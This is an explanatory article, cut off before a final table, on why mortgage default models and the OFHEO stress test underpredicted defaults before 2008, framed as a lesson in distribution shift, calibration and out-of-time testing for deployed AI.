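# Credit Models That Failed in the 2008 Crisis and Their Lessons for Deployed AI

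## How were mortgage defaults predicted before 2008, and what is distribution shift?

A default model is a statistical model that estimates the probability that a borrower will stop repaying a loan. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American mortgage lenders used default models to decide whom to lend to, rating agencies used them to grade bonds backed by mortgages, and regulators used them to set how much capital banks must hold against losses. Their builders had fitted and checked them on loans from calmer years. When house prices stopped rising in 2006 and then fell across the country, many of the models predicted far fewer defaults than occurred. Machine-learning researchers use the term distribution shift for the general problem that the data a model is used on differ from the data used to build and check it. Distribution shift can affect any AI system that learns from past data.

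### From underwriters to equations

Until about 1990, people judged mortgage applications by hand. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015*, by Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, describes loan officers who applied "knockout rules", such as fixed ceilings on the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, and used their own judgment on marginal cases. Lenders first tried to automate this work by coding underwriters' habits into what the industry already called artificial intelligence. That approach failed, and lenders succeeded with a simpler one, in which they collected records of many past loans, noted which ones had defaulted, and fit an equation to the data.

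Default models could predict foreclosures better than human underwriters. Some time after 1994, Freddie Mac, which like its sister company Fannie Mae buys mortgages from lenders and packages them for investors, had about 1,000 loans of doubtful quality. Staff scored 700 of them in a few hours with a one-page worksheet derived from a default model. Human underwriters then spent six months reviewing all 1,000. Over the first three years of the loans' lives, those that failed the worksheet went into foreclosure at almost three times the rate of those that passed. The loans the underwriters rejected did about as well as those they approved.

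By 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were both distributing underwriting software to lenders. Only Freddie Mac's program, Loan Prospector, was statistical from the start (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption*). Early versions of Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter mostly automated the old manual guidelines. Lenders used these programs even for loans they never meant to sell to either company. The 1995 version of Loan Prospector accepted about 45 percent of the same test loans, and the 2000 version accepted more than 87 percent. By then, default models were helping to decide who could borrow, and therefore which loans would be used to train the next model.

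### How a logistic default model works

The standard tool was logistic regression, or "logit". It starts from facts that the lender has on the day of the loan. The credit score, usually the FICO score, runs from 300 to 850 and summarizes how the borrower has handled past debts. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the value of the house, so a 10 percent down payment gives 90 percent. The debt-to-income ratio is the borrower's monthly debt payments divided by monthly income. Documentation records whether the lender verified the borrower's income and assets, and enters as a 1 for "low documentation" or a 0. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

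z = b₀ + b₁ × (credit score) + b₂ × (loan-to-value) + b₃ × (debt-to-income) + b₄ × (low documentation)

The sum z can be any number, and a second step squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(default) = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ)

A z of −3.9 gives a default probability of 2 percent, −2.2 gives 10 percent, and zero gives 50 percent. Adding 0.7 to z roughly doubles the odds of default, whatever its starting value. A computer finds the weights by searching for the values that make the defaults and repayments in the historical data as probable as possible.

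Real default models differ in their details. *Why Do Models that Predict Failure Fail?* (Kiefer and Mayock, 2020) counts a loan as a default if, within 24 months, it falls 90 days behind or ends in a charge-off, bankruptcy or foreclosure. It also adds inputs such as whether the owner lives in the house. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) estimates a separate set of weights for low-documentation loans, because a lender knows different things about those borrowers.

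The weights surprised the industry because credit scores mattered a great deal, while debt-to-income ratios barely mattered once the other inputs were included. Freddie Mac found that borrowers with scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to suffer foreclosure as those above 660. Foote and colleagues explain the weak effect of debt-to-income with the "double-trigger" account, in which borrowers default when they suffer a setback such as a lost job and also owe more than the house is worth. A borrower with only the first problem can sell the house and pay off the loan. A low debt-to-income ratio when the loan is made gives little protection if the borrower later loses that income, but a large down payment makes the debt less likely to ever exceed the value of the house. Freddie Mac's worksheet followed this logic, passing loans with 15 risk points or fewer. With the same down payment,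 a borrower with a score above 790 and debt payments above half of income got 14 points and passed, while a borrower with a score of 640 and payments below a third of income got 17 and failed.

The second trigger depends on what house prices do after the loan is made. None of the inputs above records that.

### Securitization, and the road to September 2008

A lender that keeps a loan loses money when the borrower defaults. Securitization moves that risk to investors by taking loans off lenders' balance sheets and turning them into debt securities (Ashcraft and Schuermann 2008, *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit*). An arranger buys the loans, pools them, and sells claims on the pooled payments in slices called tranches. The senior tranche is paid first and takes losses last. Investors relied on a rating agency's grade, and the agency began by using a default model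 to estimate how large the pool's losses might be. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had long dominated securitization, but in the 2000s Wall Street firms built a rival market, much of it in subprime loans. Subprime has no official definition, but Gorton (2008), in *The Panic of 2007*, puts the typical borrower's credit score between 500 and 660. Lenders made $190 billion of subprime loans in 2001 and $600 billion in 2006, and the share that was securitized rose from roughly 46 to 75 percent.

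Most of the dates below come from the FDIC's *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the US agency that insures bank deposits. The totals for subprime securities are from Gorton, and the New Century bankruptcy is from Duca's *Subprime Mortgage Crisis*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Subprime mortgage securities outstanding total $81 billion |
| June–July 2003 | The 30-year mortgage rate falls to 5.21 percent, and the Federal Reserve's key rate to about 1 percent |
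| Early 2004 to March 2006 | House prices rise at double-digit annual rates for 27 months in a row |
| Late 2005 | Defaults on subprime loans start to rise |
| Mid-2006 | National house prices peak |
| End of 2006 | Subprime mortgage securities outstanding total $732 billion |
| April 2007 | New Century, a leading subprime lender, files for bankruptcy |
| 2007 | Rating agencies issue more than 8,000 downgrades of mortgage and other structured securities, eight times the 2006 number |
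| March 2008 | Clients and trading partners run on the investment bank Bear Stearns, and JPMorgan Chase takes it over |
| September 7, 2008 | The US Treasury puts Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into federal conservatorship |
| September 15, 2008 | The investment bank Lehman Brothers declares bankruptcy |

House prices peaked in mid-2006 on the Case-Shiller index, and at the start of 2007 on the government index used in Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath*.

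Analysts track loans by vintage, meaning all the loans made in the same period, usually a year. In Kiefer and Mayock's data, which cover both subprime and ordinary mortgages, about 12 percent of loans made in 2007 defaulted within two years, compared with 1.4 percent of home-purchase loans made in 2015.

### Two ways for the data to shift

Write x for everything the model takes in about a loan, and y for the outcome: 1 for default, 0 for no default. The data come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of inputs and outcome. It always splits into two factors:

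P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

The first factor, P(x), is the mix of borrowers and loans. The second, P(y | x), is the probability that a borrower with given traits defaults. A default model estimates only the second factor. Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x), so borrowers with the same traits default at a different rate than before.

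Both kinds of shift plausibly happened before 2008. Among the securitized subprime loans that Rajan and colleagues studied, the low-documentation share rose from about 25 percent in 1997 to about 45 percent in 2006, which is a change in P(x). Their main argument is that P(y|x) also changed, with borrowers who looked the same on paper becoming riskier because lenders who planned to sell their loans stopped collecting soft information. Soft information is what a lender can learn about a borrower but cannot document to an outside investor.

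Covariate shift is the milder of the two, at least in principle. If a model estimates P(y | x) correctly, it doesn't need to change when the mix of borrowers does, because it will predict more defaults when more applicants are risky. This only works if the old data contained enough loans of the new kind. The FDIC notes that the rating agencies had based their models on more traditional mortgages than those being sold at the time. A model has to extrapolate for a new product, and there may be no track record to check its predictions against.

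Whether a change counts as concept shift also depends on what the modeler put into x. Take house prices, and write h for their path after the loan is made. The default rate that a model without h learns is an average over the paths in its data:

P(y | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) P(y | x, h)

Suppose that a risky borrower defaults 10 percent of the time when house prices rise and 25 percent of the time when they fall, and that these rates never change. A model fitted in years of rising prices predicts a 10 percent default rate, but when prices fall, borrowers who look identical default 25 percent of the time. P(y | x, h), where h is the direction of house prices, has not changed, and only the frequency of falling prices is different. P(y | x) appears to have changed because x leaves out h. If h is included in x, the concept shift becomes a covariate shift.

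Subprime loans were unusually dependent on rising house prices. Duca writes that borrowers who could not make their payments during the boom sold at a gain or borrowed more against their home's higher value, so defaults that would otherwise have occurred never appeared in the data. Gorton argues that lenders designed the loans around rising prices. The typical loan had a fixed rate for two or three years, then a much higher rate that pushed the borrower to refinance, which was possible only if the house had gained value.

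Adding house prices to the model is only a partial remedy. Data from years when prices only rose contain very little information about the effects of falling prices, and the United States had seen no large nationwide fall since the Great Depression. A lender would also have to forecast the prices. Kiefer and Mayock avoid the forecasting problem in their second set of models by including the actual changes in local house prices, local unemployment and mortgage rates over the two years after each loan. The remaining error in this perfect-foresight test therefore cannot come from a bad economic forecast.

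### Getting the level right and getting the order right

Calibration is agreement between the number of defaults a model predicts and the number that occur. To get the predicted number for a pool of loans, add up the predicted probabilities: 1,000 loans at 2 percent each make 20 expected defaults. Kiefer and Mayock then compute the expected-versus-actual error:

EvA = 100 × (predicted defaults − actual defaults) / actual defaults

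A negative EvA means the model predicted too few defaults. (Rajan and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so underprediction is positive in their paper.) EvA has no upper limit but cannot fall below −100, and a value of −60 already means there were two and a half times as many defaults as predicted.

A logit model with a constant term, the b₀ above, has an EvA of zero on the data used to fit its weights. This result follows from the mathematics of the fitting, so it isn't evidence that the model is good. The model therefore needs an out-of-time test, which checks it on loans from a later period.

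Discrimination is a model's ability to rank riskier borrowers above safer ones, whatever the overall default rate. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

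A hypothetical pool of loans shows how far the two properties can diverge. At the start, 80 percent of borrowers are safe and default at 2 percent, while 20 percent are risky and default at 10 percent. The model has learned both rates correctly. The mix then shifts to 60 percent safe and 40 percent risky. Finally, the true default rates rise to 5 percent for safe borrowers and 25 percent for risky ones, but the model still uses 2 and 10 percent.

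| | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | EvA | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 3.6% | 3.6% | 0 | 0.68 |
| Covariate shift: mix moves to 60/40 | 5.2% | 5.2% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Concept shift as well: rates rise to 5% and 25% | 5.2% | 13.0% | −60 | 0.71 |

The model still predicts well when the mix of borrowers changes. When default rates rise, its prediction is 60 percent too low, but it ranks borrowers as well as before. The AUROC even rises slightly, so anyone who watched only that number would conclude that the model was improving. The ranking holds because adding about 1 to every borrower's z in the logit formula gives close to the new default rates, and adding the same amount to everyone doesn't change their order.

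A lender that wants to turn away the riskiest tenth of its applicants can use a model that only ranks them by risk. An investor in a mortgage bond also needs an accurate estimate of how many borrowers will default in total, because that determines whether losses reach a given tranche. A regulator setting capital requirements needs the same estimate. Freddie Mac's contest between the worksheet and the underwriters tested only ranking, since it compared the loans that each side passed with the loans that each side failed. A model could have won it easily while being badly wrong about the overall default rate.

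## How wrong were the models that predicted individual loan defaults?

Researchers have measured the errors by rebuilding default models after the crisis and running them on the loans that went bad. In *Model Stability and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, An, Deng and colleagues (2012) fitted models to subprime loans made in 2003 and used them to predict defaults on those made in 2006. They used a logit model and a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a loan still in good standing defaults in the next period. The models predicted over 40 percent fewer defaults than occurred, even though they were given the actual house prices for the period.

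When An and colleagues also gave the models a bad house-price forecast, the error grew, but the outdated weights contributed more to it than the forecast did. This is surprising because the crisis began with falling house prices. I don't think it conflicts with the economist Christopher Palmer's finding that much of the increase in defaults between the 2003 and 2007 subprime vintages came from price declines unrelated to lending standards. Palmer finds that a 10 percent fall in prices raised default rates by 50 percent.

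A model built on 2003 loans was fitted to borrowers' responses to house price changes when prices were mostly rising. Even with the true size of the later fall as an input, it could still underestimate how strongly borrowers would respond, and the error would then be in its weights.

### Thirteen vintages, each tested on the others

An and colleagues used only fixed-rate, subprime, privately securitized loans. Kiefer and Mayock cover far more of the market. Their data come from McDash, a database of monthly payment records that has covered between 37 and 70 percent of US mortgages since 2004. It includes both loans that lenders kept and loans they sold. Kiefer and Mayock use first mortgages made from 2004 to 2016 on single-family homes, with separate models for purchases and refinancings. They track defaults in every vintage for 24 months.

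They fitted a model to the loans of a single year, used it to predict defaults in each of the 13 years, and repeated this for every other training year. That gives 169 comparisons for each type of model and loan. In 13 of them the training and test years are the same, so the logit error is zero by construction. The other 156 are out-of-time tests.

Models fitted to 2006 loans predicted 37 percent too few defaults on purchase loans made just one year later, in 2007, and 52 percent too few on 2007 refinancings. Errors could be much larger over longer gaps. A model fitted to 2015 purchase loans predicted about 85 percent too few defaults for 2007, and a model fitted to 2007 loans predicted 363 percent too many for 2015. The second percentage is higher only because an underestimate can't exceed 100 percent, while an overestimate has no limit. The first model was off by a factor of 6.6 and the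 second by a factor of 4.6. The models did reasonably well when conditions stayed similar. One fitted to 2012 purchase loans stayed within about 20 percent for loans made in each year from 2013 to 2016.

Even when given the actual future path of house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates, the models fitted to 2006 loans predicted 12 percent too few defaults on 2007 purchase loans and 32 percent too few on refinancings. This information removed about two-thirds of the error for purchase loans, but less than half for refinancings.

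Foresight helped much less in models trained on other years. For 2007 purchase loans, the average error across all 13 training years improved only from −61 to −51 percent, and the worst single error grew from −85 to −90 percent. A model fitted to one vintage has data only on the price changes those loans went through, which may be nearly all increases.

These problems continued after the crisis. With perfect foresight, models fitted to 2009 loans predicted 42 percent too many defaults on 2015 purchases and 52 percent too many on refinancings. Private securitization had almost disappeared by then, so the loss of soft information that Rajan and colleagues blame on it can't fully explain why the models were unstable. Credit card models were unstable too. *Investigating the Stability of Survival Model Parameter Estimates for Probability of Default* (Leow and Crook, 2013) fitted separate models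 to accounts that a large British bank had accepted before and after the crisis, and found statistically significant differences between their weights.

### On paper, the loans barely changed

Kiefer and Mayock report the average traits of each vintage. These are the figures for purchase loans:

| | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulted within 24 months | 3.5% | 5.1% | 8.6% | 11.8% |
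| Credit score | 708 | 708 | 705 | 705 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 27% | 32% | 33% | 36% |
| Loan-to-value ratio | 79% | 79% | 81% | 83% |
| Fixed-rate share | 58% | 66% | 78% | 90% |
| Conventional loans with private mortgage insurance | 20% | 19% | 20% | 29% |
| House prices over the next 24 months | +21% | +7% | −5% | −12% |
| Unemployment rate over the next 24 months | −16% | −8% | +27% | +106% |

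The default rate more than tripled while the average credit score fell by less than four points. Borrowers took on more debt relative to their incomes and home values, but some of the early change may reflect which companies supplied data, because the number of loans in the sample more than doubled between 2004 and 2005. The largest changes came after the loans were made. House prices rose 21 percent for the 2004 vintage and fell 12 percent for the 2007 vintage, while the unemployment rate fell by 16 percent for the 2004 vintage and doubled for the 2007 vintage. The recorded credit quality of refinancings deteriorated more, with the average score falling from 707 to 695 and the loan-to-value ratio rising from 64 to 70 percent. Their default rate rose sevenfold, from 1.7 to 12.1 percent.

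The model fitted to 2006 purchase loans and the one fitted to 2007 loans both rated the 2007 loans as slightly safer than the 2006 loans, perhaps because of the move to fixed-rate loans. The 2006 model underpredicted 2007 defaults by 37 percent. Its predicted rate was about 7.4 percent, lower than the 8.6 percent in its own training data. The 2007 model overpredicted 2006 defaults by 47 percent, which implies a predicted rate of 12.6 percent, higher than the actual rate for 2007. Because the models use data on individual loans, they can detect a growing group of very risky borrowers that averages hide, but they detected none in 2007. A lender that ignored the 2006 model and assumed that 2007 would repeat the 2006 default rate would have underestimated defaults by 27 percent, a smaller error than the model's.

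### Why the effect of a down payment changed

The models' weights varied widely with the year the loans were made. In the model fitted to 2007 purchase loans, a borrower with no down payment was about 18 percentage points more likely to default than a similar borrower who put down at least 40 percent. In the model fitted to 2016 loans, the difference was 0.9 points. The corresponding gap between borrowers with credit scores below 550 and those with scores above 800 shrank from 36 points to 4.8.

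Percentage points exaggerate some of these changes. In a logit model, raising only the constant adds the same amount to every borrower's z, which widens the percentage-point gaps between borrowers when most of them have a low risk of default. The overall default rate was 6.5 times as high for 2007 loans as for 2016 loans, and the credit-score effect was 7.5 times as large, so most of the change in that effect could come from the higher overall default rate. The effect of a zero down payment was about 20 times as large, which is much harder to explain by the overall rate.

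Kiefer and Mayock explain the change with a simplified linear model. Suppose that some trigger, such as owing more than the house is worth, causes default, and that its effect never changes:

default = β₀ + β₁ × trigger + noise

The lender can't see the trigger in advance, so it uses the loan-to-value ratio, x, as a stand-in. For loans made in year s, the two are related by

trigger = δ₀ₛ + δ₁ₛ × x + noise

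Substituting the second equation into the first gives

default = (β₀ + β₁δ₀ₛ) + β₁δ₁ₛ × x + noise

The weight the lender estimates is β₁δ₁ₛ. When prices rise everywhere, δ₁ₛ is small because few borrowers owe more than their house is worth, whatever their down payment. When prices fall, δ₁ₛ is large because borrowers with small down payments go underwater first. The estimated weight therefore changes even though borrowers respond to being underwater as they did before.

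Loan records don't show δ₁ₛ, so the researchers estimated it from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a survey that has followed American households since 1968. Among mortgage holders surveyed between 1999 and 2003, a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher raised the chance of being underwater two years later by about 1 percentage point. The increase was 3.8 points for those surveyed in 2007 and 5.3 points for those surveyed in 2009. The relation between a household's current and later ratios of mortgage payments to income hardly changed. This supports the researchers' explanation, because the relation that changed is the one that depends on house prices.

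It may also explain part of the error that remained with perfect foresight. Adding the change in house prices as a separate input lets the model raise everyone's predicted risk when prices fall, but the weight on the down payment stays fixed unless the modeler also adds a term that combines the two.

### Random forests and mixed training data

A logit model imposes a particular formula, and a more flexible method might have avoided these errors. Kiefer and Mayock tested this with a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts loans through yes-or-no splits and predicts whether a loan will default. They used 2,000 trees and classified a loan as a default if at least 70 percent of the trees predicted one.

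Even with perfect foresight, the forest was usually less accurate than the logit model. A forest fitted to 2007 purchase loans predicted 543 defaults for the 2015 vintage, but 9,619 occurred. The counting method may explain part of the error. The trees were trained on equal numbers of defaults and non-defaults, and the 70 percent cutoff was tuned on 2004 loans, so there is little reason to expect that cutoff to give the right total in other years. However, training on the original proportions made the results worse. These results are evidence against only one version of one method, and newer machine-learning models might do better.

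The other possible repair was to train on a mix of good and bad years. For each test year, they fitted a model to the loans from all 12 other years. The table shows the errors for 2007 purchase loans, in percent:

| Training data | Logit | Logit with perfect foresight | Random forest with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, average of 13 models | −61 | −51 | −57 |
| One year, worst underprediction | −85 | −90 | −96 |
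| All years except 2007 | −55 | −4 | +216 |

The mixed data nearly eliminated the error for a logit model that was also given information about the future. They also made the weights more stable, with the effect of a zero down payment staying between 5 and 7 percentage points whichever year was left out. Without information about the future, the mixed model still missed more than half of the defaults in 2007 and did worse than the model fitted only to 2006. Its predictions reflected an average of good and bad years, so they were too low for a crash and too high for a recovery. For 2015 purchase loans, it overpredicted defaults by 111 percent.

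The refinancing results are less encouraging. With perfect foresight, the mixed logit model overpredicted 2015 defaults by 563 percent. For 2007, the published table lists the same error, −79 percent, with and without foresight, which may be a copying mistake. The near-perfect result for 2007 purchases therefore only weakly supports a general rule. Mixed data prevented the random forest's most extreme underpredictions but often produced huge overpredictions.

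### Why a random hold-out sample would have missed the problem

A common way to check a model is to set aside a random part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and measure how well it predicts the part set aside. This hold-out test detects overfitting, where a model has fitted accidents of its training data. It can't show how well the model will predict if conditions change later, because both parts come from the same years and the borrowers in both faced the same house prices.

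The 2006 purchase loans show how misleading a random hold-out test can be. If a lender had held out a random fifth of the roughly 734,000 loans and fitted a logit model to the rest, chance alone would typically have put the predicted number of defaults off by about 1 percent. The model would have looked very accurate, but its error on the next year's loans was 37 percent. A larger hold-out sample would only have made the lender more confident. An out-of-time test exposes the model to different economic conditions, provided that conditions changed between the two periods.

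No lender making loans in 2007 could have used the model fitted to 2006 loans, because the 24-month outcomes of loans made in December 2006 were not known until December 2008. At the start of 2007, the latest vintage with complete outcomes was 2004. Using its 3.5 percent default rate as the forecast for 2007 purchases gives an error of −70 percent. Lenders working in real time therefore probably faced a larger error than the 37 percent in the study, although a model would have adjusted the 3.5 percent rate for changes in the loans.

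Lenders could have learned sooner how their loans were performing by counting missed payments in the first few months. *Subprime mortgage default*, a study of privately securitized adjustable-rate loans, dates the first detectable deterioration in borrowers to late 2004. But that estimate uses loan records through 2009, and the start of a trend is easier to find in hindsight.

Hindsight also affects which models and years get tested. The researchers built their own models, and lenders may have used other inputs or used their own judgment to adjust the output. For example, the inputs Kiefer and Mayock list don't include whether the lender verified the borrower's income. They measured calibration but not discrimination, so their results don't show how well the same models would have ranked applicants. Although they made 169 comparisons, their data contain only one nationwide fall in house prices.

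## Why did the government stress test pass Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac until they failed?

Outsiders have to guess what most lenders' default models looked like before the crisis, but the government published all the equations and weights of the one it used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Their supervisor, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), used the model in a stress test, which calculated losses under an assumed bad scenario to set how much capital the two companies had to hold. The test took effect in the third quarter of 2002, and both companies passed it in all 24 quarters it was in force, the last of which ended on June 30, 2008. Ten weeks later the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

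In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, a 2015 Federal Reserve Bank of Boston paper, Frame, Gerardi and Willen reran the test with various repairs to see which would have helped. To show how much confidence the test once inspired, they cite the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag, who concluded in 2002, in a series of papers named for Fannie Mae, that a company meeting the standard had a risk of insolvency of "effectively zero".

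The stress test was easy to pass because it required little capital. From 2003 to 2007, its requirement for Freddie Mac was less than 2 percent of the company's assets, while a simpler legal minimum required between 3 and 4.5 percent. Fannie Mae's 24 passes make its record look better than it was, because OFHEO later made it correct its accounts. The corrected figures put its capital below the legal minimum in 2002 and 2003, and almost exactly at the stress test's requirement in 2003.

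### How the test worked

A 1992 law told OFHEO to calculate how much capital each company would need to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses and large movements in interest rates. The calculation began with a model of what borrowers do. In any quarter a borrower can default, pay off the whole loan early (usually by selling or refinancing), or carry on. The model therefore extends the logit formula to three outcomes:

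P(default) = e^(z_D) / (1 + e^(z_D) + e^(z_P))

Here z_D and z_P are weighted sums of the inputs, one for default and one for early repayment. OFHEO fitted the weights to a 10 percent sample of the companies' loans made from 1979 to 1997, using records of how the loans performed through 1999.

The model predicted default from the loan's age, its original loan-to-value ratio, whether the borrower was an investor, whether the borrower had passed up good chances to refinance, and the probability that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth. It estimated that probability from the change in a regional house price index since the loan was made and from how widely individual prices scatter around the index. By the published weights, a borrower with more than a 35 percent chance of being underwater had about 11 times the odds of default of a borrower with a chance of 5 percent or less.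 The model had no input for documentation or for credit scores, which OFHEO did not have when it fitted the weights.

The law based the test's bad scenario on the worst mortgage losses on record for a group of neighboring states with at least 5 percent of the US population. OFHEO's final rule, *Risk-Based Capital* (2001), took those losses from loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. Of these loans, 14.9 percent defaulted within ten years, and the average default cost 63.3 percent of the loan balance. OFHEO adjusted the model's loan-to-value weights to bring its predictions closer to those losses. For the ten years of the test, it assumed that house prices everywhere would follow the path they took from 1984 to 1993 in the West South Central region (Texas, Oklahoma, Arkansas and Louisiana). It ran the test once with sharply rising interest rates and once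 with sharply falling ones, and used the worse result.

The stress test then converted the predicted defaults into dollar losses. The companies earned about 0.2 percent of a loan's balance per year for guaranteeing it, and lost money when the borrower defaulted. In an example from Frame and colleagues, four loans total $510,000. Two default within three quarters, one costing 20 percent of its remaining balance and the other 49 percent, for a total of $79,665. Fees over the same period are $383. Discounted to the start, the net loss is 14.7 percent of the original $510,000. At that fee rate, a default that costs 49 percent of the balance wipes out a year's fees from 245 loans of the same size, so the result depends heavily on how many defaults the model predicts.

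Finally, OFHEO found the month in which the company's capital would be lowest. If a company started with $10 billion and had $1 billion left, in today's money, in its worst month, it needed $9 billion to survive. The law added 30 percent for bad management and operational failures, which raised the requirement to $11.7 billion. This company would therefore fail the test even though it survived the scenario.

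### The weights were out of date

Frame and colleagues could not get the companies' loan records, so they used a commercial database that identifies loans the companies owned or guaranteed. They studied 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75 percent of the companies' business. They first ran OFHEO's model with the actual path of house prices and interest rates.

Even with this perfect foresight, the model predicted that about 0.5 percent of loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2.0 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008, so the predictions were 75 and 80 percent too low. *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2013), an earlier version of the study, looked one quarter ahead and found a similar gap in June 2008, when the model predicted that 0.14 percent of loans would default and 0.53 percent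 did. The model had also predicted too few defaults from 2000 to 2006, when actual defaults averaged about 1.5 times the prediction. But only about one loan in a thousand defaulted each quarter then, so an error of that size would have cost little.

The researchers then kept OFHEO's formula and inputs but refitted the weights every quarter, using the most recent seven years of data. This roughly halved the errors after 2006. The weights on the loan-to-value ratio had changed greatly. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had put down less than 10 percent was about four times as likely to default as one who had put down at least 40 percent. By the end of 2008, the first borrower was 16 times as likely to default. The gap between the two borrowers' z_D in the formula had doubled, from about 1.4 to 2.8.

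Kiefer and Mayock attributed the same instability to using the loan-to-value ratio as a proxy for whether the borrower later goes underwater. OFHEO's model estimated the chance of being underwater directly, so its loan-to-value weights should have been steadier, but the estimate may have been too crude to help much. It relied on average prices across several states, which can hide steep local falls. It also grouped together all loans with more than a 35 percent chance of being underwater, so further price falls did not raise the predicted risk of loans already in that group.

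Refitting didn't make the model accurate, because new weights can only reflect defaults that have already happened. In the 2013 version, the refitted model predicted too many defaults in 2006 and early 2007. In late 2008, actual defaults were still 1.5 times its prediction, compared with almost four times the original model's prediction.

### Credit scores improved the ranking but not the total

Frame and colleagues next added credit scores, loan documentation and county unemployment rates to the refitted model, and replaced the regional house prices with county ones. The new model predicted the steep rise in defaults in 2006 and 2007, but predicted too many defaults from 2008 to 2010.

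County house prices and unemployment accounted for most of the difference. The evidence is weaker for unemployment than for county prices, because in the 2013 version adding unemployment had almost no effect until 2008 and then made the overshoot worse. But that version added the year each loan was made before it added unemployment. The year may have captured some of unemployment's effect, since a variable's apparent contribution depends on which others are already in the model.

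Adding credit scores and documentation barely changed the predicted total in either version. This makes sense because the companies' borrowers changed little on paper. Among new loans, the 10th-percentile credit score fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007, a drop too small to account for a several-fold rise in defaults. But Frame and colleagues found that credit scores improved the model's ranking of individual borrowers more than any other addition, although the refitted model without them already had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.82.

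### How much earlier a better test would have failed them

A better default forecast matters here only if it changes the capital requirement, so Frame and colleagues ran the full ten-year test with each version of the model for every quarter from 2000 to 2009. They used OFHEO's house price scenario, and then the path that prices actually took from the end of 2006. In both cases, they compared the estimated losses with the legal minimum capital for mortgage guarantees, which was 0.45 percent of the balance.

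| Version of the model | Losses exceed 0.45% under OFHEO's scenario | Losses exceed 0.45% under the actual price path | Estimated loss in Q3 2008 under OFHEO's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | Q3 2008 | Q4 2007 | 0.51% |
| Refitted every quarter | Q4 2007 | Almost a year earlier | 1.7% |
| Refitted, with extra variables | Near the end of 2007 | By Q3 2006 | 3.7% |

With the original weights and scenario, estimated losses first exceeded the minimum in the quarter the government took over the companies. Either refitting the weights or using a harsher scenario alone moved that date three quarters earlier. The fullest model, using the actual price path, estimated losses of 0.67 percent in the third quarter of 2006, two years before the takeover.

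That two-year figure depends on hindsight, because nobody in 2006 knew how prices would move. A supervisor could have assumed an equally deep fall, but would have had to defend that assumption without a national precedent in the modern price data. The result for refitting alone is more realistic, since it uses only loan data from before each test. It is also less impressive, because by the fourth quarter of 2007 house prices had been falling for more than a year on the Case-Shiller index and New Century had been bankrupt for months.

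Acting on the warning would also have been difficult. OFHEO would have had to make the companies raise large amounts of capital quickly, charge higher fees or buy fewer mortgages. Frame and colleagues point out that this would have made mortgages harder to get and might have deepened the crisis.

The quarters are approximate. The calculation covers credit losses on one type of mortgage. It leaves out the adjustments OFHEO made to match the 1983–84 loans, because the researchers lacked the data to redo them for the new models. They don't expect this to have biased the results much.

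### A bad scenario that began with rising prices

In OFHEO's scenario, house prices fell 11 percent from peak to trough, compared with almost 18 percent in the actual crisis on the government's index. The timing differed even more. After ten quarters, prices in the scenario were still 2 percent above their starting level, whereas in the crisis they had fallen 9 percent. OFHEO had copied the regional price history from 1984 onward, including the years before prices there fell.

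Frame and colleagues think the early rise in house prices probably lowered the loss estimates considerably, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. The rise also gave borrowers time to refinance or otherwise pay off their loans, and a loan paid off while prices are rising can't default when they later fall. For *OFHEO's Risk-Based Capital Stress Test* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, OFHEO simulated how new loans with 5 percent down payments would perform in the scenario with falling interest rates. After ten years, 19.5 percent of the original balance had defaulted and 4.7 percent was still outstanding, so borrowers had paid off about three-quarters of it.

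The researchers criticize the ten quarters in which nothing bad happened to house prices, not OFHEO's choice of a fall of only 11 percent. They argue that a scenario milder than what later happened explains why the companies failed despite the test, but does not by itself show that the test was badly designed. A regulator could choose a scenario so extreme that the companies would never fail, but the capital needed to pass it might cost more than the added stability was worth.

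### The loans that were missing from the test

Even the most complete model, using the actual path of house prices, showed that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were well capitalized for most of the period. Taken literally, the results mean that the companies could have survived the same housing bust with no capital if it had come two years earlier. Frame and colleagues find this implausible because the recorded quality of the companies' loans had changed only modestly.

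One explanation is the test's assumption of "no new business". The test covered only the loans a company already held or had contracted to buy, and let them run off over ten years without being replaced. But the companies constantly bought new mortgages. According to GAO, their purchases in each year from 1991 to 2000 equaled between 17 and 51 percent of the previous year's portfolio. A test at the end of 2005 left out nearly all the loans made in 2006 and 2007, which produced more than half of the companies' 2008 defaults on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages.

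The older loans looked safe because house prices had risen since they were made. In 2006 the companies' average loan was about 55 percent of the current value of the house. A price fall of 11 percent would raise that to 62 percent, and a fall of 18 percent to 67 percent, still a long way from underwater. People who bought at the peak had only their down payments to protect them. The expected losses in the third quarter of 2008, under OFHEO's price scenario, differ sharply by the year in which the loan was made:

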